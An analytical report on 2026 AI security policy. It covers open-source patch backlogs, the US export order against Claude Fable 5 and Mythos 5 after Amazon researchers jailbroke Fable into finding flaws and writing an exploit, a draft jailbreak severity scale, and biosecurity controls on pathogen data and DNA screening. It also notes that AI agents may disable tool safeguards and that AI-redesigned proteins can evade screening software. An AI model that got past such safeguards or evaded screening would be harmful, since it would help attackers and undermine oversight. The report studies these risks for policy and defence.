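| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
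| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 14%, or 75 of 530, although that figure covered only serious flaws. Anthropic said at the time that many reports were recent, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that the people who write patches were overloaded. Some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. By November, the recency of the reports was a less convincing explanation.

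The number of patches rose from 421 in late August to 629 in early November, an increase of about 21 a week. At that rate, the flaws already reported would take about four years to fix. That estimate is probably too high, because some reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. But it had also not yet reported most of the possible flaws its models had identified.

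Companies that scan their own code can patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects, because they can change the code themselves, while an open-source patch usually has to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks.

Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic withholds details because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and the convention is to wait 90 days. It does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so others can later check that it hasn't altered the record.

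Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined that record for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. The detailed ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's summary claimed 421. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real, partly because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. That inference is weak because an entry can count as withdrawn just because someone edited it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The gap in severity ratings is stronger evidence, and it suggests that headline totals of "critical" flaws overstate the danger.

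Garrity also noticed that maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Other researchers had presumably found them independently. Criminals can do the same, and they have more time to do so each month a flaw waits for review. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It launched free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help defend infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. In August it had also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. More scanning will add to the backlog unless the money also pays for people or tools to write and check patches.

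### Between a patch and its installation

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Anthropic warned in May that users often take a long time to do so, and that models like Mythos make it much quicker and cheaper to exploit flaws in the meantime.

The company advised software developers to release security fixes sooner and network operators to test and install them faster. It also recommended basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, which help even when a patch arrives late.

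A filter that blocked every search for flaws would not shorten the delay between a patch's release and its installation, and it would leave more flaws for someone else to discover. A block on writing exploits is better aimed, because it hinders attackers during that delay, when they can study the patch to learn where to look. But a website's own security team may also want a working exploit then, to check that its servers are safe. A team that applies for Anthropic's lowest access tier on the day the patch is released will wait about two days if Anthropic meets its target, and that tier covers checking flaws but not developing exploits.

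## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic's filters and vetting for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 took effect, the US Commerce Department imposed a much broader control on both models. From June 12, 2026, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use them for any purpose. The department dropped the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block one technique.

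### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government the date several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports a stronger claim from a person close to Anthropic, that the government had approved the release after joint testing.

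On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

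The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the order to threaten criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access without a licence. The order covered "deemed exports", so it applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it switched off both models for every customer that evening.

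| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| July 1 | The general public worldwide | The approved US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed other partners |

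The partial release of June 26 covered more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and access returned the next day.

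Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person and every use. The regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also raised the question of whether a company that gives people access to a model has "exported" anything. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

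In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, read the report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn Fable's output into scripts for testing patches.

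Anthropic later found that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities when given the same material. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had only got Fable to do routine defensive work that Fable's unusually wide safety margin normally blocked.

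This is good evidence that the results in the report were harmless. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a method tried only on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed a better experiment. Testers would try to exploit real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, without being told where the flaw was. Some would use Fable with the reported technique, and others would use the two weaker models. If only the testers using Fable succeeded, the bypass would have given attackers a capability that the weaker models did not. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in the Amazon report.

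It also covers only Amazon's findings. Officials also received reports that several other companies had jailbroken Fable, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. On June 26, two weeks into the shutdown, CNAS considered the severity of the problem still unsettled.

### The government's reasons

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them from someone else, but he gave no facts to support the warning. Freifeld (2026) described a copy of the letter for Reuters.

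David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the controls in a post that Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got through the guardrails separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. A senior White House official likewise called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", in remarks that NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* repeats.

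Anthropic's account differs mainly on how much the company knew. Amodei argued in Friday's calls that the bypass was narrow, and the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have pressed hard for a withdrawal without showing the company why they thought it was necessary.

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also relays a Semafor report of a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Good evidence of such access would greatly strengthen the officials' case, but they have not published any.

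### The case for stopping first

On June 12, officials knew that capable researchers had defeated part of the protection around a model that Anthropic itself considered better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled people. They didn't know how far the bypass went, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model running. An export lawyer argues in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the cautious course in that position is to stop access at once and "adjudicate the technical merits later". Stopping access is reversible, and it keeps the model from writing exploits that the government couldn't take back once someone had them.

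Officials also had reason to doubt that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

Suppose a serious bypass would cause $500 million of expected damage for each week Fable stayed online, and removing Fable would cost legitimate users $50 million a week. Removal then makes sense if there is more than a 10% chance that the bypass is serious. Nobody could have ruled out a chance that high on the first evening. But by the same reasoning, officials should have restored access as soon as testing brought the chance below 10%. The order applied "until further notice" and set no date for reviewing the evidence.

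The order was also badly matched to the danger. A bypass of Fable's filters works equally well for American and Chinese criminals, yet the order restricted only foreigners, and Anthropic already barred users in China. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. The Glasswing partners didn't need to bypass Fable's filters because they already had Mythos with fewer safeguards, so cutting them off did nothing about the technique Amazon had reported. A separate concern about theft might justify including Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders used information from a data breach to get into an earlier, restricted Mythos model in April. But that would be an argument for tighter security at the partners, which officials could have demanded before the release if Anthropic did tell them the date in advance.

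A narrower order could have suspended Fable's cybersecurity functions and left the rest of the model running. Fable's classifiers could already redirect requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have sent every request that touched on security or code there for a week or two. It is unclear whether either side proposed this. It would have depended on the same classifiers that Amazon had just bypassed, although recognising the subject of a conversation is easier than distinguishing attack from defence.

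### Objections from security professionals

Moussouris argued that the researchers had succeeded only because they asked for things defenders ask for every day. On this view, removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software, and other models, including foreign ones beyond the reach of American export controls, either had it already or soon would. Anthropic picked Moussouris to review the report, which is a reason for some caution. But Moussouris also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and claimed at the time to be the only outside expert who had read it.

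Alex Stamos, former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their main claim, that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories knew the work well but, by Moussouris's account, had not read the Amazon report. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 is more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and that only the safeguards keep Fable from matching it.

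The comparison with other companies is more damaging to the government's case. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. That position is coherent, but it means the order depended more on how capable the underlying model was than on how serious the bypass was. Under such a rule, even a minor jailbreak could take a sufficiently strong model off the market. Anthropic expects that some jailbreaks will always exist, and warned that applying the standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

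Some critics objected only to the procedure. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on an advanced model might sometimes be right, but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, in a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Anthropic, too, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

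### What defenders lost

The documented losses are losses of access, and nobody in this dispute estimated how many attacks or unfixed flaws followed. The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and those abroad lost it for longer. The order also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, which had been testing Fable's safeguards and was one of the few outside bodies able to judge how serious the bypass was. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it disappeared.

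The Glasswing partners who answered Anthropic's survey verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, or around 1,000 a day. If the order had stopped all such work for two weeks, it would have delayed about 14,000 findings. That is a rough upper estimate, and the true number was probably much smaller because Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models remained available. Even fewer of those findings would have led to a patch in that time, because open-source maintainers were slow to fix the flaws already reported to them.

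The immediate loss was modest for defenders without special access, because they had been able to use Fable for only three days and it had refused so much security work that people in the field joked about it. Other customers lost a general-purpose model because of a dispute about hacking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies that had built Claude into their sales or coding software might have to find and reroute every connection that could reach the two models.

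### The settlement

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, Fable may give information too general to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other jailbreaks or variants of the technique designed to evade it.

Anthropic gave no figure for how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the classifier would flag. Before the order was lifted, Moussouris had predicted that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour and that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction turned out too strong for the specific technique, but the second was right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris adds that most of the organisations affected will never qualify for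 Mythos. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives an example of the effect on defenders: its writer, who works on security, asked Fable for recent research on jailbreaks and was switched to Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier is hard to justify by the company's own standards. It does almost nothing to stop attackers who can get the same results from Haiku 4.5, and its false positives get in programmers' way. Anthropic's published policy lets Fable find flaws that other widely available models can find, but the retrained classifier blocks one way of finding them. The block is easier to defend if the technique might have worked on harder targets, as the government feared. Otherwise, its main benefit was restoring access to the rest of the model.

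Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the staff agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its announcement. Anthropic, the company under examination, made the staff's judgment public without a method or any results. The judgment also applies to the safeguards in place on June 12. If CAISI's staff thought those were already very strong, the department might have learned this by asking them before it sent the letter.

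The agreement went well beyond the classifier. Lutnick's letter of June 30, which The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes, says that Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them;
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

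In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could run their own tests before a broad release. It also promised to notify them of significant jailbreaks, give them its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

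The control on users had shrunk to a filter against one technique, but the government gained a larger role in future releases. Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyse and approve" Fable. Four weeks earlier, the president's executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. But by the time of Lutnick's announcement, an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

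Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that the episode would make AI companies less open with the government about their models. Anthropic lost its two best products for over two weeks because of a report about one technique, which gives companies an incentive to share less. The notification duties in the settlement counter that incentive, but they bind only Anthropic.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

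Officials and Anthropic had argued over how serious the bypass was without a shared way to measure severity. When Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools don't already provide | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
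| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

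The sum of the scores gives a level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's example of level 4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, while getting a model to produce a textbook database attack counts as level 0.

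Capability gain carries more weight than the other axes because a score of zero there ends the assessment at level 0. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been far more serious in December 2021 than today, when it rates 0 because there are other ways to find the flaw.

The Amazon technique would rate 0 by this method if Anthropic's comparison is conclusive, however easy the technique was to use or discover. If thezvi's experiment had shown that the technique also worked on flaws only Mythos could find, the rating could have been much higher. The scale would therefore not have ended the June argument by itself, but both sides could have used it to decide which test to run.

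Assessors may raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak has exposed a critical, unknown flaw in common software, or if no fix is likely soon. This guards against the formula underestimating a danger but leaves no way to correct an overestimate. The draft does not commit any government to a particular response at each level. Anthropic says only that it will start work on countermeasures immediately when it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

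CNAS had proposed a similar scale a few days earlier. It scores jailbreaks by how many kinds of request they work on, whether they survive long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the material they unlock is, and how many people could obtain the method. The proposals differ more in who does the scoring, since the CJS draft would let a company rate a jailbreak of its own product. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. The government's response would depend on the result.

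Resilient Cyber expects that to make the scale less credible and would rather hand it to an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author, a founding member of that project, also warns against relying too heavily on a single number. Security teams spent years prioritising patches by CVSS score, the standard severity rating for vulnerabilities, although the score didn't account for whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach it. Similarly, the CJS axes don't reflect that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

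Anthropic published the scale in July 2026 as an "early draft" and asked for comments. It was still working with its partners to turn the draft into an agreed standard.

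## Controls on pathogen data and on DNA orders

The June export order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran Fable and Mythos on its own computers and could switch them off. Most of the AI built for biology can't be switched off this way, because the models are usually small, universities make the majority of them, and developers often post the code for anyone to copy. Governments and researchers have therefore looked for other controls. One proposal would restrict the data from which a model could learn about dangerous viruses. Another control, already in use, is to screen orders for synthetic DNA before the supplier makes it.

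### Small models, mostly without safeguards

*Biological design tools* are AI models that learn from DNA, proteins or other molecules, whereas chatbots learn mainly from text. One tool might propose a protein that binds to a given target on a cell. Another might predict from a virus's genetic sequence whether existing drugs would still work against it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up vaccine development and to predict which variants would escape immunity. An attacker could also want to know which variants would escape immunity.

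The fullest recent count is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned it.

| | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Code for running the model is public | 58% |
| Training data is public | 46% |
| Weights (the model's parameters) are public | 23% |
| Users can reach the model only through a programming interface | 3.8% |
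| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, leaving out leading general models such as GPT-5.2 | 1.4% |

Among the leading general models, 95% had safeguards. The low figures for the other models may be slight underestimates, because an AI system extracted the details of all but 72 models and people then checked only the entries that reported a safeguard. Many of the unprotected tools would be of little use to an attacker.

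Whether developers hold back the risky tools matters more, and the evidence so far suggests that they don't. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed the potential for misuse of 57 leading AI biological tools. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they should be reviewed case by case, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools rated as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, which works out at eight of the 13. The assessment found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easy it was to get.

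Compute thresholds do little about this. Most of the biological models in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and the known training runs range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The revoked 2023 limit of 10^23 FLOP for biological models would have covered only the largest. A lower limit might not help much. Epoch AI and Heim and Koessler all think data matters more than compute in biology.

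Filters on chatbots miss these tools too, because a user who has downloaded a tool can run it without sending requests to the chatbot's company. The company can still monitor what its own AI agents do with such tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, since agents may ignore or disable them. It recommends that developers combine access restrictions, logs and human review for higher-risk work.

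### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers have tried to make open models safer by limiting their training data. The team behind Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, trained it on about nine trillion base pairs from all domains of life. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (people, other animals, plants, fungi and related organisms) to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). ESM3's developers also removed viral proteins from the training data for the version of their protein model that they released openly.

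The omissions had the effect the developers wanted. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect the fitness of viruses that infect humans, and ESM3 got noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses.

Legitimate virologists lost the same abilities. A vaccine team, for example, can't rely on the model to identify mutations that help a human virus. The data left out of Evo 2 also covered much more than dangerous viruses, so the model is weaker even for a plant scientist studying a tomato virus. These results are benchmark scores, though, so they don't show how much real research suffered.

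Omitting the data did not give lasting protection once the weights were public. In a later study, researchers restored part of what Evo 2 had lost, including a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. That is a long way from making a new pathogen, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most users of open-weight models will lack the skill or motive to undo a safeguard, and that the main worry is the few who are highly motivated.

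Leaving data out of training therefore slows casual misuse, but it offers lasting protection only if the developer keeps the weights private or the missing data is hard to obtain. Human virus sequences are easy to obtain. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences.

Developers have also had to guess which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data carries meaningful risk.

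### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu and other researchers proposed such guidance in *Science* in February 2026. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical side of the plan. The plan sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it, with tighter access at each level.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
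|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed: the provider logs use and limits bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity and a hardware security key |
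| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for a particular use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families with human pandemic potential more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural strains | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

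The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. Bloomfield and colleagues put "the vast majority" of biological data in BDL-0, although they give no percentage. The rules would also cover only newly created data, so data that is already public would stay public.

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before anything left. Health researchers already use this method for patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. A team could train an AI model inside the environment but could not remove the model's weights if the data were highly hazardous. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for very large training runs. It would also be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay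 for a platform that small laboratories could share.

A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules. Before collecting data, a project's lead scientist would decide which level the data belonged to. A committee would check that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues drew these features from the record of NIH, where committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and refusals are hard to appeal. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, whom most American research rules don't cover.

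The proposal has a narrow aim, but its wording is still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American policies as too vague for asking scientists what an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce. Yet their own draft defines each restricted level by what a model is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. They know the definitions need work, and want the board to replace them with lists of viral families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two committees could easily assign the same dataset to different levels, much as officials disagreed about the tuberculosis grants.

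### Objections to restricting data

The most concrete objection is that controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, examines the early months of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the coronavirus on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how its spike protein attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

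The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but someone must first decide that one has begun. In January 2020, an expert panel would have had to judge an outbreak of unknown scope, perhaps before the panel had ever met. The essay praises the proposal but calls for a faster exception that doesn't wait for a committee. It might work to lift restrictions automatically for 60 days on any virus newly found in people and let the board reimpose them. This would also open the data when an attacker might find it useful, but that risk seems reasonable when vaccine teams across the world need the data at once.

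The levels also rest on the uncertain scientific assumption that a model needs experimental measurements, such as how tightly a viral protein binds to a receptor, to learn the most dangerous things. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the restrictions on BDL-3 and BDL-4 would protect less than they seem to, and the sequences that mattered would mostly be public. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says it is unresolved whether controls on human-pathogen data would be enough or would have to extend to broader biological data. Wider controls would hinder far more legitimate research.

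Many of the virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were sceptical of both the near-term benefits and the near-term risks of biology-specific AI, though they expected to revise their views as the technology matured. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, is concerned that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from published material, which would weaken any control on a single tool or dataset.

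Pannu answers that experts have been bad at predicting what AI will be able to do, and that precautions against the worst outcomes are worthwhile even when nobody knows when they might happen. Data can't be recalled once it is posted openly, so waiting for proof is risky. That argument is convincing for BDL-4, where there is little data and the danger is greatest. It is much weaker for BDL-1, because so many similar sequences are already public that logging access to new ones would inconvenience virologists and barely hinder anyone else.

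Restrictions can also apply to the tools instead of the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a January 2026 report by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for NTI, proposes tiers of access to biological AI models according to their risk. This suits models that developers run on their own servers, but it comes too late for models whose weights are already public.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

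Laboratories have bought synthetic DNA online for decades. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the supplier makes and ships the molecule. Some laboratories now own *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA on site.

Suppliers screen orders before synthesis. Software compares the ordered sequence with *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the order fits their work. A match doesn't necessarily end the order, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus. The supplier's staff investigate the match and may ask the customer for an explanation.

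This follow-up can make screening worthwhile despite many false positives. Suppose one order in 100,000 is malicious, and the software flags 95% of malicious orders and 1% of legitimate ones. It flags about 1,000 legitimate orders for every malicious order it catches. If the supplier refused every flagged order, screening would be worthwhile only if an average misuse did more than about 1,050 times as much harm as an average legitimate order does good. If customers instead lose only 5% of an order's value through a short delay, the figure falls to about 53. This lower figure optimistically assumes that staff clear every legitimate order and no malicious one.

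AI can make hazardous DNA orders harder for screening software to detect. Many screening programs look for similarity to known hazards, but AI protein-design tools can produce a sequence that looks quite different and may have the same function.

In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, then ran the resulting sequences through four programs used to screen DNA orders. The programs did not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. After the researchers worked with the programs' makers on updates, the software caught on average about 97% of the sequences judged most likely to keep their function.

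The 97% applies only to that group of sequences and to 2025's design tools. The researchers judged function by computer, without making the proteins, so some of the missed designs might not have worked. The Frontier Model Forum wrote more cautiously in July 2026 that upgraded software can detect "some" sequences that AI has reformulated, and that screening methods will have to keep changing. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark on which every AI agent tested beat the median human expert at tasks that included evading screening.

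The Microsoft researchers told suppliers and officials about the gap before they published, which gave the makers time to fix it. They left the most sensitive data and methods out of the open paper. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, holds these and checks each applicant's identity and purpose before deciding who may see them. This arrangement already restricts access to biological data, though on a far smaller scale than the BDL proposal.

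### The law on screening in late 2026

The United States first issued screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made buying only from suppliers that screen a condition of federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking whether they had done so.

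The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
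- They must check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and send test orders to check whether suppliers and their software detect those sequences. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers had largely attested to their own compliance. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The duties take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

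The policy's main gap is that it can be enforced only through federal funding. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further criticisms that biosecurity experts made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but noted that it leaves out short sequences and that a customer can split orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that it covers only new benchtop machines, not those already in laboratories, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

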